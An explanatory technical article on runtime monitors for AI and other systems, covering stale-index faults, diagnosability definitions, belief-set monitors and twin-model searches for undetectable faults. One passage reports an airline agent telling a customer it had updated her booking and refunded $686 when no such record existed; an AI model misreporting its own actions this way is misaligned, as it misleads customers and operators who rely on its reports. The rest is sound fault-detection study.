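# Runtime monitors that distinguish faulty from healthy AI behaviour

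## What does it mean for a monitor to tell a faulty AI system from a healthy one?

A runtime monitor reads the observable behaviour of a running system and gives a verdict, such as "healthy", "faulty" or "cannot tell". The idea comes from engineering. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) describes components in satellites, trains and cars that read sensor data and raise alarms when something breaks. Recovery modules act on those alarms without waiting for a person. Operators of AI systems now use monitors too, because small changes in data or surroundings can degrade a model that passed its tests before release. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers on the practice.

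Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that studies monitors. It examines one run of a system as it happens, whereas model checking, an older technique, analyses every possible run of a model in advance. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, call a property monitorable if a monitor can verify it at runtime. Some properties are not monitorable, so it makes sense to ask whether any monitor could verify the property in question before building or relying on one.

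### A customer-service agent with a stale index

Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent is a language model that searches an index of the company's policy pages and answers from the results. A nightly job rebuilds the index. On Monday the job stops working and nobody notices. On Wednesday the retailer cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. On Friday a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes. The search brings up the old page, and the agent politely tells her she has 30 days and includes a link. Nothing has crashed, response times are normal, and the reply looks like thousands of correct ones before it.

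An AI tool can give wrong answers because its source is out of date. In a statement on outages at its retail site, Amazon traced one incident to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames systems that let one user's error spread too far. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a string of incidents. Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* describes pricing errors by an Australian supermarket's shopping assistant, and notes that a language model with a weak connection to live data can quote old prices.

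An outdated page can mislead even a model that would have answered correctly without it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had changed, and gave models one document supporting the old answer. That document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had got right without it. Four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so the same deference to retrieved pages also makes such an agent work when the pages are current. Rebuilding the index does not fully solve the problem if old pages stay in it. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, the search returned the stale version of a fact 53.0% of the time, because the old and new statements name the same thing and match the question about equally well.

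In the retailer's case, the *system* is the language model together with the search function, the index and the rebuild job. This boundary matters because the language model alone worked correctly, answering faithfully from the page it was given. A *trace* is the sequence of states or events that one run produces. Here it contains every question, search, retrieved page and reply, as well as the contents of the index and the policy in force at each moment. An *observation* is the part of the trace that reaches the monitor. If the monitor receives only the questions, replies and response times, the date of the last rebuild is in the trace but not in the observation.

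A *fault* is a departure from intended behaviour, and someone has to decide which departure counts. The rebuild job stopped on Monday, the index began to contradict current policy on Wednesday, and the first customer got a wrong answer on Friday. If the retailer defines the fault as an index that contradicts current policy, the fault begins on Wednesday. An alarm on Tuesday would then be a *false alarm*, and if the monitor never raised an alarm, that would be a *missed fault*.

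The *detection delay* is the number of steps between the fault and the alarm. If each conversation counts as a step, an alarm 400 conversations after Wednesday's change has a delay of 400. Bozzano and colleagues let a designer require an alarm exactly a given number of steps after the fault, within that number of steps, or at some later time. The last option would be little use to the retailer because it allows any number of wrong replies before the alarm.

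A monitor needs three possible *verdicts*, "healthy", "faulty" and "cannot tell". As Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification*, a run may go on indefinitely, but the monitor has only its beginning, and usually only part of that. The correct verdict is "cannot tell" until the observations are enough to show whether the run is healthy or faulty.

### Failure without an error

Conventional software often fails visibly, with a crash, an error code or a missing file. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists faults, errors and failures as separate threats to dependability. Writers on AI monitoring tend to use these terms more loosely. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses "fault" and "failure" interchangeably and applies both to a neural network that executes correctly but gives a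 wrong answer.

One example is a self-driving car's obstacle-detection network that receives a camera image unlike those in its training data. The code finishes without an error, but the detection is wrong. The network applies the same arithmetic to any input of the right format, and none of that arithmetic tests whether the input resembles the training data, so there is no error message for a monitor to catch.

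Such a failure can also occur when the inputs are familiar. The retailer's customers ask the same questions as before, in the same words, but the right answer has changed. Naveed and colleagues call this concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions, and distinguish it from data drift, in which the inputs themselves shift away from the training data. A monitor that compares this week's questions with last year's would not detect the stale index. The retailer also can't simply measure the agent's accuracy, because nobody marks live replies as right or wrong. According to the same review, correct labels are often unavailable at runtime, and operators use drift as a substitute.

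### Checking a rule and inferring a hidden fault

Some monitoring tasks need no knowledge of how the system works. For example, a rule might say that a supervisor must approve every refund above $200 before it is issued. If approvals and refunds both appear in the monitor's event stream, the monitor can compare the stream with the rule, whether a language model, a script or a clerk issued the refund. This is why, as Bollig notes, runtime verification can work without a model of the system.

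Whether a monitor can check a rule depends on what data it receives. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated her reservation and refunded $686, though the database had no record of it. A monitor with access to the database can enforce the rule that each announced refund must have a matching entry, but one that reads only the conversation has nothing to compare the agent's fluent confirmation with.

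The stale index is harder to detect. The rule "every reply agrees with current policy" is easy to write, but the monitor in the example has no access to current policy. It has to infer a hidden fault from visible effects, which requires some knowledge of how the system behaves when healthy and when faulty. Suppose the retailer edits its delivery page at least once every seven days, the index includes each edit within a day, and the monitor receives the version number of every page the agent retrieves. If the agent retrieves the same version of the delivery page on two occasions more than eight days apart, the index must be stale. The monitor can't infer this from a single reply. It has to combine the version numbers with the two facts about the schedule, and the inference fails if either fact is wrong, for example if the editor is on holiday and misses a weekly edit.

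In Bollig's general form of this reasoning, the observer considers at each moment every run of the model that fits the observations so far. If all of these runs contain the fault, the observer can be certain of it. If only some do, the observer cannot yet reach a verdict.

Knowledge of the system also helps a monitor that checks rules. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds assumptions about the system's timing to such a monitor. The experiments illustrate how the monitor could then reach some verdicts earlier and handle rules about events it could not observe. A monitor needs knowledge of the system to infer a hidden fault, though this knowledge is optional for checking rules about visible events.

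### Two reasons why a monitor misses a fault

A monitor may raise no alarm because its builders made a mistake. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant agent that Wu designed and operates. Of the system's 827 automatic checks on its own configuration and behaviour, 67 ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time, because their instructions sat in a field with a different name from the one the program read. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass. The 22 failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone noticed, and people reading the agent's output caught roughly 70% of them. Wu studied only one system and included only incidents that the automatic checks had missed, so the figures are weak evidence of how often agents fail silently elsewhere.

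Repairing a monitor does not help if its observations lack the information needed to tell faulty behaviour from healthy behaviour. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies agents that query online databases. An agent asks how many samples meet two conditions, A and B. Because a filter is misnamed, the database ignores B and counts every sample that meets A. It returns a well-formed reply with a success code, and nothing in the reply distinguishes it from a correct one.

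Extra queries can expose the fault. The number of samples that meet A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet A. If 120 samples meet A and 30 of those also meet B, a healthy database returns 30, 90 and 120 for these three queries, and 30 plus 90 equals 120. A database that ignores the second condition returns 120 for all three, so the first two counts add up to 240 instead of 120.

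Dip and colleagues then tested how much the extra queries helped. With no protection, agents built on seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of faulty runs. Adding a language model judge that could block suspect results, but didn't have the extra queries, reduced this only to 70.8%. When the same judge was also given the results of the extra queries, the rate fell to 6.1%, so the improvement came from the added information. This method would still miss a fault that keeps the sum correct.

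Sometimes the information a monitor needs does not exist yet. Bozzano and colleagues give the example of a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can tell from a working one until someone tries to switch it on. The retailer's agent is in much the same position between Wednesday and Friday. Until a customer asks about returns, its conversations are identical to those of an agent with a fresh index.

The same paper defines its terms so as to separate these two reasons. An alarm is *correct* if it goes off only when the fault has occurred. It is *complete* if it stays silent only when no fault has occurred or the available observations could not have revealed one. A monitor can therefore meet both requirements and still miss faults, and improving its code will not help. Whether the sensors carry enough information depends on a separate property of the system, *diagnosability*, which means that every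 fault can be inferred with certainty from the observations within a bounded delay. Verifying a monitor requires checking diagnosability as well as the alarm's correctness and completeness.

A badly built monitor also needs a different remedy from a well-built one that lacks information. The first needs repair, and the second needs another, carefully chosen observation. The retailer might give the monitor the date of each retrieved page, but an old page may still be in force. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models whether an old document still applied. The models changed their answers only slightly when given dates alone. Once told explicitly when the old guidance had ceased to apply, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, changed its answer in all 50 cases where it should have.

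### White, grey and black boxes

How much a monitor can infer depends on how good a model of the system its designers have. Bollig distinguishes three idealised cases. The model of a *white-box* system accurately reflects the implementation. The model of a *grey-box* system deliberately omits some things or leaves them open, such as what the environment will do next. A *black-box* system has no reliable model, and only its runs are available.

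The retailer's agent mixes all three. The rebuild job is a short program that an engineer could model exactly. The agent as a whole could be a grey box, in which the language model may return any reply that the retrieved page supports. The language model by itself is a black box for this purpose, even if the retailer has a copy of its weights. Some authors use the terms to describe the monitor's method instead. Antonante and colleagues call a monitor white-box if it uses knowledge of how the monitored algorithm works, and black-box if it checks only the algorithm's outputs.

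The strongest methods for verifying monitors require a *compact model*. This is a description of the system's healthy and faulty behaviour that marks which is which and has enough structure for a solver (a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints) to search it exhaustively. The description is short, but the number of states it covers can be enormous. Thirty yes-or-no variables, such as whether last night's rebuild ran or whether the returns page has changed since, have over a billion combinations, yet a page of formulas may be enough to describe how they change. Bozzano and colleagues write their models this way. Each formula stands for a whole set of states, so a solver can rule out large sets without checking each state.

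A language model's weights are also a precise description of its behaviour, since together with the input and the sampling procedure they determine how the model responds. But there are billions of them, and nothing in them identifies "30 days" as the wrong answer after Wednesday.

### Three things called a twin

Engineers use "twin" for three different tools, only one of which can be used to prove something about a monitor in advance.

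The *coupled twin model*, also called a twin plant, is two copies of a compact model that a solver forces to produce the same observations. The solver looks for a *critical pair*, which is a faulty run and a healthy run that give the monitor identical observations. For the retailer, a week with a stale index and a week with a fresh one would form a critical pair if customers asked only about opening hours in both. The search runs before deployment and needs no live data.

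A *reference run* is a recorded or parallel run of a copy believed to be healthy. The operator compares the live run with it. The retailer could send each question to a second agent with a freshly built index. On Friday one agent would answer "30 days" and the other "14 days", and the disagreement would raise an alarm. The method fails when both copies share the fault. If both agents read the same stale index, they will agree on the wrong answer. Similarly, in experiments by Dip and colleagues, the faulty databases returned the same wrong number however often the agent asked.

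A *digital twin* is a simulation of a particular real system that engineers keep updating with data from that system. They compare its predictions with what they measure and treat a large enough gap as a sign of a fault. The gap may also mean that the simulation is wrong.

If a system agrees with a reference run or a digital twin for a week, that is evidence only about that week. If an exhaustive search of the coupled twin model finds no critical pair (a faulty run and a healthy run that produce the same observations), the result covers every run the model allows, including runs with faults that have never happened, but it is only as reliable as the model.

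## When can any monitor detect a hidden fault?

In the summer of 1992, the control engineer Feng Lin visited Ford, which wanted cars to diagnose their own failed components on the road. Around the same time, Kasim Sinnamohideen of Johnson Controls, which makes heating and ventilation equipment, took a similar problem to the University of Michigan. The parts of a heating system that fail are usually hard to reach. Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018) recall in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* that both companies had only limited sensor data, so they needed a model of the system to infer what had gone wrong.

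The Michigan group began with a heater made up of a controller, a valve, a pump, a boiler, a fan and a heating coil, with one sensor for flow and one for pump pressure. The group modelled each fault, such as a valve sticking closed, as an event that no sensor registers directly. If the valve sticks while it is supposed to be closed, nothing changes at first. The sensors can reveal the fault only later, when the controller signals the valve to open and the flow stays at zero.

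### The definition

*Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) defines when such delayed evidence is good enough. In its model, a system generates sequences of events, only some of which the observer can see. A hidden fault *f* is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, whenever *f* has occurred and at least *n* more events have followed, every sequence that the model allows and that looks the same to the observer also contains *f*.

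The definition is strict because a single run in which the fault stays hidden makes the system undiagnosable. The same *n* must also work for every run. The original definition covers several types of fault and requires the observer to identify which type occurred.

Bollig writes the same requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G(e → X^D K P e)

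The symbols have these meanings:

- e: the fault occurs at this step.
- P e: the fault occurs at this step or occurred at an earlier one.
- K: the observer knows that what follows is true, meaning that it holds in every run of the model that fits the observations so far.
- X^D: what follows holds D steps later.
- →: if the left side is true, so is the right side.
- G: all of this holds at every step, and the system must satisfy it in every run.

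The full formula means that whenever the fault occurs, the observer knows D steps later that it has occurred. The observer in this definition remembers every observation and draws every valid conclusion from them. Early detection therefore also satisfies the formula, because the observer still knows about the fault D steps after it occurs.

### Four small systems

Bollig uses four small systems to show what the definition allows and rules out. One can picture each as a machine with a green light and a red light, which the observer checks at every step. A healthy run shows green forever. A faulty run contains exactly one hidden fault, which can occur at any step. The table shows what the observer sees if the fault occurs at step 3.

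| System | Observations when the fault occurs at step 3 | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | green, green, green, green, red, red, and red from then on | 2 steps |
| S2 | green at every step | never detected |
| S3 | green, green, both lights off, green, and green from then on | 0 steps |
| S4 | green for three steps, green for any further number of steps, then red from then on | always detected, with no limit on the delay |

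In S1 the light turns red two steps after the fault, and it never turns red in a healthy run. One step after the fault the observer has still seen only green, so S1 is diagnosable with D = 2 but not with D = 1. In S2 a faulty run looks exactly like a healthy one. In S3 both lights go off at the moment of the fault, so the observer can detect it immediately.

The result for S3 depends on Bollig's assumption that the observer registers every step, even one without a light. If it registered only the lights, it would see an unbroken series of greens in both cases and could not detect the fault in S3, just as it cannot in S2. A monitor with a clock can also use elapsed time as evidence. In an example from Bozzano and colleagues, a battery's initial charge and discharge rate are known, so the monitor can calculate how much charge should be left and compare this with the battery's reported state,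 which it could not do without a clock. Real observations can also arrive late or get lost. *Provably Accurate Verdictors* (Köhl, 2024) develops methods that account for both problems when building monitors from a model.

In S4 the light always turns red after a fault, but for any D the designer chooses, some faulty run stays green for longer than D. S4 is therefore not diagnosable in the usual sense, but it does satisfy a weaker formula, G(e → F K P e), where F means "at some later point".

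The retailer's stale index can behave in the same way. The monitor that compares versions of the delivery page needs two retrievals more than eight days apart. If the retailer assumes only that customers will keep asking about delivery from time to time, the monitor will eventually detect a rebuild job that has stopped permanently, but the next question might come tomorrow or in a year. If the retailer instead sends the agent a test question about delivery every day, the monitor will raise the alarm within ten days of the job stopping.

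In many models, eventual and bounded detection coincide. Bollig notes that this happens if the model has finitely many states and every endless path through them counts as a possible run. If a fault could stay hidden for any length of time, a faulty run and a healthy run could look the same for more steps after the fault than there are pairs of states. Some pair of states would then occur twice, and both runs could repeat the steps in between forever, so the fault would never be detected. S4 avoids this only because its model has an extra rule that the light must turn red at some point after a fault. A designer who adds such a rule assumes that the evidence will arrive, without saying when.

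### Why diagnosability decides whether a monitor exists

The definition of diagnosability doesn't mention monitors, but Bollig proves that a system is diagnosable with delay D exactly when there is a monitor that meets two conditions. The monitor must raise an alarm on every run in which a fault occurred at least D steps ago, and it must stay silent on every run that has had no fault so far. A monitor here is any function that takes the observations so far and returns either an alarm or silence.

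Suppose first that the system is not diagnosable with delay D. Then in some run a fault occurs and the observer still does not know about it D steps later. By the definition of K, the model must allow a fault-free run with the same observations up to that step. Any monitor receives the same input from both runs, so it must give the same verdict on both. An alarm would be false on the fault-free run, and silence would miss the deadline on the faulty run, so no monitor can meet both conditions.

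If the system is diagnosable with delay D, a monitor can detect every fault within D steps without false alarms. The monitor raises an alarm exactly when every run of the model that matches the observations so far contains a fault. A healthy run never triggers the alarm, because it matches its own observations and contains no fault. D steps after a fault, diagnosability guarantees that every matching run contains a fault, so the alarm is on. It stays on because later observations can only rule out runs, and the remaining runs still contain their earlier faults.

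The argument that no monitor can work on an undiagnosable system applies to every monitor, because it assumes only that identical inputs lead to identical verdicts. A neural network trained on years of data from S2 would do no better than a ten-line script. A monitor that makes random choices would also fail, because it would raise the alarm with the same probability on both runs, while the two conditions require a probability of one on the faulty run and zero on the healthy run.

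Monitors can be useful even on undiagnosable systems, because the result applies only to monitors that must be right every time. Suppose a machine's light turns red after some faults and stays green after others. The machine is undiagnosable, but a monitor can still catch the faults that turn the light red. Bozzano and colleagues therefore also define diagnosability for individual runs. They call a monitor *maximal* if, in every run where the observations eventually make the fault certain, it raises the alarm as soon as they do. The monitor in the proof above is maximal whether or not the system as a whole is diagnosable.

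### Tracking every possible state

A practical version of the monitor in the proof only needs to track the states that runs matching the observations could have reached, rather than list every such run. Bollig calls this collection of states a *belief set*. Each state in it is marked to show whether a fault occurred on the way there. When a new observation arrives, the monitor starts from each state in the set and follows every transition that would produce that observation. The states it reaches form the new belief set. The monitor raises an alarm when every state in the set has the fault mark.

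S1 needs only three states:

- *healthy*, in which no fault has occurred. The next light is green, and the machine either stays healthy or moves, by a hidden fault, to *just failed*.
- *just failed*, in which the fault occurred at the latest step. The next light is green, and the machine moves to *failed earlier*.
- *failed earlier*, in which every following light is red.

The monitor starts with the set {healthy}. After the first green light, the machine might have failed at that step, so the set becomes {healthy, just failed}. After a second green light, the set becomes {healthy, just failed, failed earlier} and stays the same while the light is green. Only *failed earlier* can produce a red light, so when one appears, the set shrinks to {failed earlier} and the monitor raises the alarm.

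Sampath and colleagues computed these sets in advance and built a machine, called a *diagnoser*, with one state for each set that can arise. A model with *n* states has 2^*n* possible sets, so the diagnoser can be exponentially larger than the model.

For some systems, no monitor design can avoid this growth. One example is a device that sends a stream of zeros and ones. At an unpredictable moment it sends a stop signal, then repeats the bit it sent 20 places before the signal. A hidden fault makes it repeat the wrong bit. Because the stop signal can come at any time, the monitor must always store the latest 20 bits, which have over a million possible combinations. A model of the device needs only 45 states, because it can branch at each bit on the possibility that this is the one to repeat, and each branch stores only that bit and a count.

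A monitor can still run on such a system without storing the full table, by keeping the current set and computing the next one when an observation arrives. For the 45-state model, the current set takes 45 bits of memory, one per state. The diagnoser's size matters more if engineers want to inspect every possible verdict before deployment, or if the monitor has no time to compute the next set. Bozzano and colleagues note that fault detectors on board a spacecraft have little computing power and that engineers may be unable to change them after launch.

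### Deciding is easier than building

The original test for diagnosability searched the diagnoser for loops in which a fault could stay ambiguous forever, so it could take exponential time. According to Lafortune and colleagues, two groups independently discovered in the early 2000s that testing diagnosability doesn't require building the diagnoser.

This is because one faulty run and one healthy run with the same observations are enough to show that a system is *not* diagnosable. An algorithm can therefore search through pairs of states, as the coupled twin model does, instead of larger sets. The 45-state model has 2,025 pairs of states but about 35 trillion sets. In Bollig's version of the result, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a system is diagnosable with delay D. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states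 and of D.

Polynomial time can still be a long time, because a short model can have a billion states, and so a billion billion pairs.

It is harder to decide whether a monitor could ever become certain of a hidden fault, in even one run. A monitor can do so exactly when the system lacks *opacity*, a security property that holds if an observer can never be certain that a secret event has occurred. A pair of runs is not enough to answer this question, because showing that a fault is detectable in one run means ruling out every healthy run with the same observations. Bollig shows that deciding opacity is PSPACE-complete, so most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method for it exists.

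### Certifying that nothing has gone wrong

Operators often want to know that a system is healthy as well as to hear when it has failed. Bollig expresses this as a second formula:

X^D G(H ¬e → K Y^D H ¬e)

Here ¬ means "not", H means "at every step up to now" and Y^D means "D steps ago". From step D + 1 onwards, whenever a run has had no faults so far, the observer must know that it had none up to D steps ago.

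For a single observer, this requirement is equivalent to detecting every fault within D steps. Both fail exactly when a faulty run and a healthy run look the same to the observer for D steps after the fault. The observer then cannot tell which run it is watching, so it cannot be sure that the fault occurred in the faulty run or that there was no fault D steps ago in the healthy one.

The guarantee of health is always D steps out of date. In S1, seeing only green up to step 100 guarantees that no fault occurred at step 98 or before. The machine might still have failed at step 99 or 100, because the light would not yet be red. Similarly, if the retailer's daily test question detects a stopped rebuild job within ten days, it can only guarantee that the job had not stopped for good as of ten days ago.

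### Several observers who each see a part

Large systems often have several monitors, each of which observes only part of the system. Lafortune and colleagues trace some of the early work on this setup to two research groups in Rennes, which were trying to interpret the large numbers of alarms in telecommunication networks. Usually, at least one monitor is required to detect a fault within D steps of its occurrence. The system raises an alarm as soon as any monitor does.

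With several observers, detecting faults and certifying their absence are no longer equivalent. Bollig shows this with two observers who each see a single, different signal and do not communicate.

In one of his examples, nothing happens until a hidden fault occurs. At the next step the system emits either signal 1 or signal 2, and after that it stays quiet. Either way, one of the two observers sees the signal and knows that a fault has occurred, so together they detect every fault within one step. But neither can ever certify that the system is healthy, because an observer that has seen nothing can't rule out that a fault has occurred and the signal went to the other observer.

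Another example reverses the situation. At the first step the system emits signal 1, emits signal 2 or suffers a hidden fault, and then nothing more happens. If the run is healthy, one of the observers sees its signal and knows at once that no fault has occurred. If the fault occurs, neither observer sees a signal, but each must allow that the other might have seen one, so neither ever detects the fault.

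In both examples the observers could resolve the uncertainty by sharing their observations. Two silent observers in the first system could conclude that no fault had occurred before the latest step, and in the second they could conclude that one had. But Bollig also describes a system that emits both signals at the first step whether or not a fault occurs, so the observers learn nothing about the fault even together.

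An operator with several separate monitors therefore cannot conclude that the system is healthy when none of them raises an alarm, even if every fault would trigger at least one of them. To certify health, the operator may need another component that receives all the monitors' observations.

### Rules that no finite observation can settle

Diagnosability concerns hidden faults. The related property for rules about visible events is *monitorability*. Under Bollig's definition, a rule is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has seen so far, the run could still continue in a way that settles whether it satisfies the rule.

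In the classical version of the question, the monitor observes every event but has no model of the system, so it must allow for any sequence of events. Whether it can detect a fault then depends only on the rule being checked. The table applies Bollig's classification to four rules that a retailer might write.

| Rule | In symbols | Can a finite observation confirm it? | Can one refute it? | Monitorable? |
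|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every large refund has an approval | G p | No | Yes | Yes |
| The customer gets a reply at some point | F p | Yes | No | Yes |
| The index is rebuilt again and again, forever | G F p | No | No | No |
| From some point on, every reply is correct | F G p | No | No | No |

A single unapproved refund permanently violates the rule in the first row. No observation can show that the rule about rebuilding the index has been violated, because the job might start again tomorrow. Nor can any observation show that the rule will be satisfied, because a thousand rebuilds do not prove that there will be another. A monitor for this rule would therefore output "cannot tell" forever. The literature calls an observation *ugly* if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict, and every observation is ugly for this rule. If the retailer adds a deadline, such as at least one rebuild every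 24 hours, a monitor can report a violation after one day without a rebuild.

Monitorability is much weaker than diagnosability, because it requires only that a verdict remain possible, whereas diagnosability guarantees one within a fixed delay after every fault. For example, a monitor for the refund rule will never reach a verdict on a run in which every refund has its approval. In S4, the rule "no fault ever occurs" is monitorable because a red light could appear at the next step and settle the question. But S4 is not diagnosable, since the red light may take any length of time to appear.

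For hidden faults, both properties depend on a model that rules out some sequences of events. Bollig represents a complete black box as a model that allows every possible sequence. Under that model, visible rules such as the one on refund approvals remain monitorable, but hidden faults do not. For every faulty run, the model also allows a healthy run with the same observations, so the observer cannot tell the two apart, as in S2.

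## How does comparing two copies of a model show whether faults can be detected?

The coupled twin model is used to search for critical pairs, the faulty and healthy runs that a monitor cannot tell apart. Jiang, Huang and colleagues proposed the method in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (2001) as a faster alternative to building a diagnoser. Yoo and Lafortune published a related method in 2002. Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada showed in *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking* (2003) how existing verification software could carry out the search, and tried it on a NASA model of a space vehicle.

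### Searching through pairs of states

The search has five steps:

1. Make two copies of the model. One of them, the faulty copy, may fail. Delete every fault from the other, so that it always stays healthy.
2. Start both copies in an initial state.
3. Let the copies take observable steps only together, and only when both steps produce the same observation. Either copy may take a hidden step alone.
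4. Record each pair of states that the copies reach, with a mark that shows whether the faulty copy has failed yet.
5. Among the marked pairs, look for a loop in which the faulty copy moves at least once.

If there is such a loop, a faulty run and a healthy run can look the same forever. Otherwise, any run that continues long enough after a fault will produce observations that no healthy run could.

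### An agent that loses its search tool

Consider an agent that calls a search tool, waits for the result, and then makes another call. The monitor sees each call (a) and each result (b), and nothing else. A healthy agent starts in state 0 and alternates between two states:

0 –a→ 1 –b→ 0

While the agent is waiting in state 1, a hidden fault can break its connection to the tool and move it to state 2. The pending result still arrives, but the next call gets no answer, and the agent repeats that call for ever:

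2 –b→ 3 –a→ 4 –a→ 4

The table lists every pair that the search reaches, with the state of the faulty copy first.

| Pair | Faulty copy's next step | Healthy copy's next step | Next pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | a | a | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | b, or the hidden fault | b | (0,0) after b, (2,1) after the fault |
| (2,1) | b | b | (3,0) |
| (3,0) | a | a | (4,1) |
| (4,1) | a | b | none |

The loop between (0,0) and (1,1) does not matter, because no fault has occurred there. After the fault, the copies pass through (2,1), (3,0) and (4,1). At (4,1) the faulty copy can only make another call and the healthy copy can only receive a result, so they have no next step in common.

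The monitor therefore detects the fault at the third observation after it occurs. The three observations are a result, a call and a second call, and a healthy agent never makes two calls in a row. No monitor could raise a reliable alarm after two observations, because a healthy agent would also have produced a result and a call.

Now suppose that the connection keeps working, but the hidden fault stops the tool's index from updating. Results continue to arrive, and some of them are out of date. The last step of the model changes to:

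4 –b→ 3

At (4,1), both copies can receive a result, which takes them back to (3,0). From there, both can make a call and return to (4,1), and they can repeat this cycle forever. The faulty agent and the healthy agent both produce call, result, call, result, so a monitor that sees only calls and results will never detect the stale index.

The retailer could fix this by having the tool attach a warning to each result when the index is overdue for a rebuild. Let c stand for a result with the warning. If a healthy agent never receives c, and the last step becomes 4 –c→ 3, the copies disagree at (4,1) again and the monitor detects the fault at the third observation, as it did with the broken connection.

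Giving the monitor more signals might not help. If it also received the length of each call, and faulty and healthy agents made calls of the same length, the loop would remain. But Bittner (2016), in *Formal Failure Analyses for Effective Fault Management*, proves that a diagnosable system stays diagnosable when the monitor receives more signals, because a healthy run that already differed from the faulty run will still differ from it.

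### Why the search gives the right answer

The critical pair for the stale index lasts for ever. The broken connection also produces a faulty run and a healthy run that look the same, but only for two observations after the fault. The delay the designer allows determines how long a critical pair must last to count against the system. In Bollig's test for a delay of D steps, the pair must last until D steps after the fault.

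Diagnosability requires only that some fixed bound exist. For a model with finitely many states, the theorem is that a fault is diagnosable exactly when no critical pair lasts forever, that is, when step 5 of the search finds no loop.

If there is a loop, the copies can follow it any number of times. For any proposed bound, there is then a faulty run that continues past the bound and a healthy run with the same observations. No bound works, so the fault is not diagnosable.

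For the other direction, suppose the fault is not diagnosable, and let N be the number of states in the model. Then some faulty run continues for at least N² events after the fault and still matches a healthy run. If we record the states of both runs just after the fault and again after each later step of the faulty copy, we get at least N² + 1 pairs. Only N² distinct pairs are possible, so some pair repeats, and the steps between its two occurrences form a loop in which the faulty copy moves.

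The proof also gives an upper limit on the detection delay. If there is no loop, no healthy run can match a faulty run for N² events after the fault, so a monitor can always detect the fault by then. For the five-state agent, the limit is 25 events and the actual delay is three.

The search has to consider at most 2N² pairs. The faulty copy has N states, each with or without the fault mark, which gives 2N combinations, and each combination can be paired with at most N states of the healthy copy. For the agent, the limit is 50 pairs, and the search reaches five of them.

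Standard algorithms quickly find loops among this many pairs. In *Verification of the Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems in WATERS*, McGrath (2018) added such a check to a software toolkit for modelling automated systems. The check uses Tarjan's algorithm, which finds groups of states that can all reach one another, and prints a counterexample if the system is not diagnosable.

### Handing the search to a solver

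Listing pairs of states one at a time works only for small models. In *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms*, Rintanen and Grastien considered it impractical for models with about 10,000 states or more, because 10,000 states give 100 million pairs. They describe a system of identical six-state components for which this approach already failed with eight components.

They instead write the search as a logical formula, which is true if two runs of *n* steps produce the same observations, only one run contains a fault, and the two runs end by returning to an earlier pair of states. A SAT solver, which looks for values that make a formula true, tries *n* = 1, then *n* = 2, and so on. With 40 components, which have up to 6⁴⁰ combinations of states, the solver took about a hundredth of a second to rule out *n* = 3. The shortest loop had four steps, regardless of the number of components.

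Showing that there is no loop is harder. If the solver finds none up to *n* = 100, there could still be one at *n* = 101. For a model with *q* yes-or-no variables, the most obvious safe stopping point is *n* = 2^(2*q*), which is usually far too large for the solver to reach.

Rintanen and Grastien therefore suggest a second formula. It starts from a rough description that includes every pair of states the copies can reach and perhaps some they can't. The solver then lets the fault occur and checks whether the copies can agree for *n* more steps. If they can't, the fault is diagnosable. If they can, the check is inconclusive, because the solver may have started from a pair the copies never reach.

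Cimatti and colleagues use a model checker instead. The user gives it a model and a temporal formula, and it searches for a run of the model that satisfies the formula. One of their examples is a main valve that controls flow through the line that feeds an engine. A spring keeps the valve closed, and a smaller solenoid valve opens it by directing pneumatic pressure against the spring. The main valve has two position sensors, and the solenoid valve has none.

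Suppose the controller tells the solenoid valve to open, and the sensors do not show the main valve opening. Something is wrong, but either valve might be stuck, or both sensors might have failed. To find out whether a monitor could tell which valve is stuck, the engineer sends the same commands to both copies of the model, requires their sensor readings to match, and gives the model checker this formula:

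F (solenoid valve stuck in copy 1 ∧ main valve stuck in copy 2)

Here F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". A run that satisfies the formula is a critical pair in a broader sense, because both of its halves contain a fault. The states of copy 1 form a run in which the solenoid valve sticks, and those of copy 2 form a run in which the main valve sticks. Both runs have the same commands and sensor readings, so a monitor might detect that something had failed but could not identify which valve to repair.

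This formula asks whether the monitor can separate the two faults immediately, because Cimatti and colleagues' method doesn't allow for a delay. Bittner's formulas do. For a fault that never goes away, the formula for a delay of D steps amounts to:

F (same ∧ Y^D e₁ ∧ H ¬e₂)

In this version the copies may produce different observations, and "same" stays true only until they do. The rest of the formula requires that copy 1 had the fault D steps ago (Y^D e₁) and that copy 2 has never had it (H ¬e₂). If no run of the coupled model satisfies the formula, a monitor can detect every such fault within D steps.

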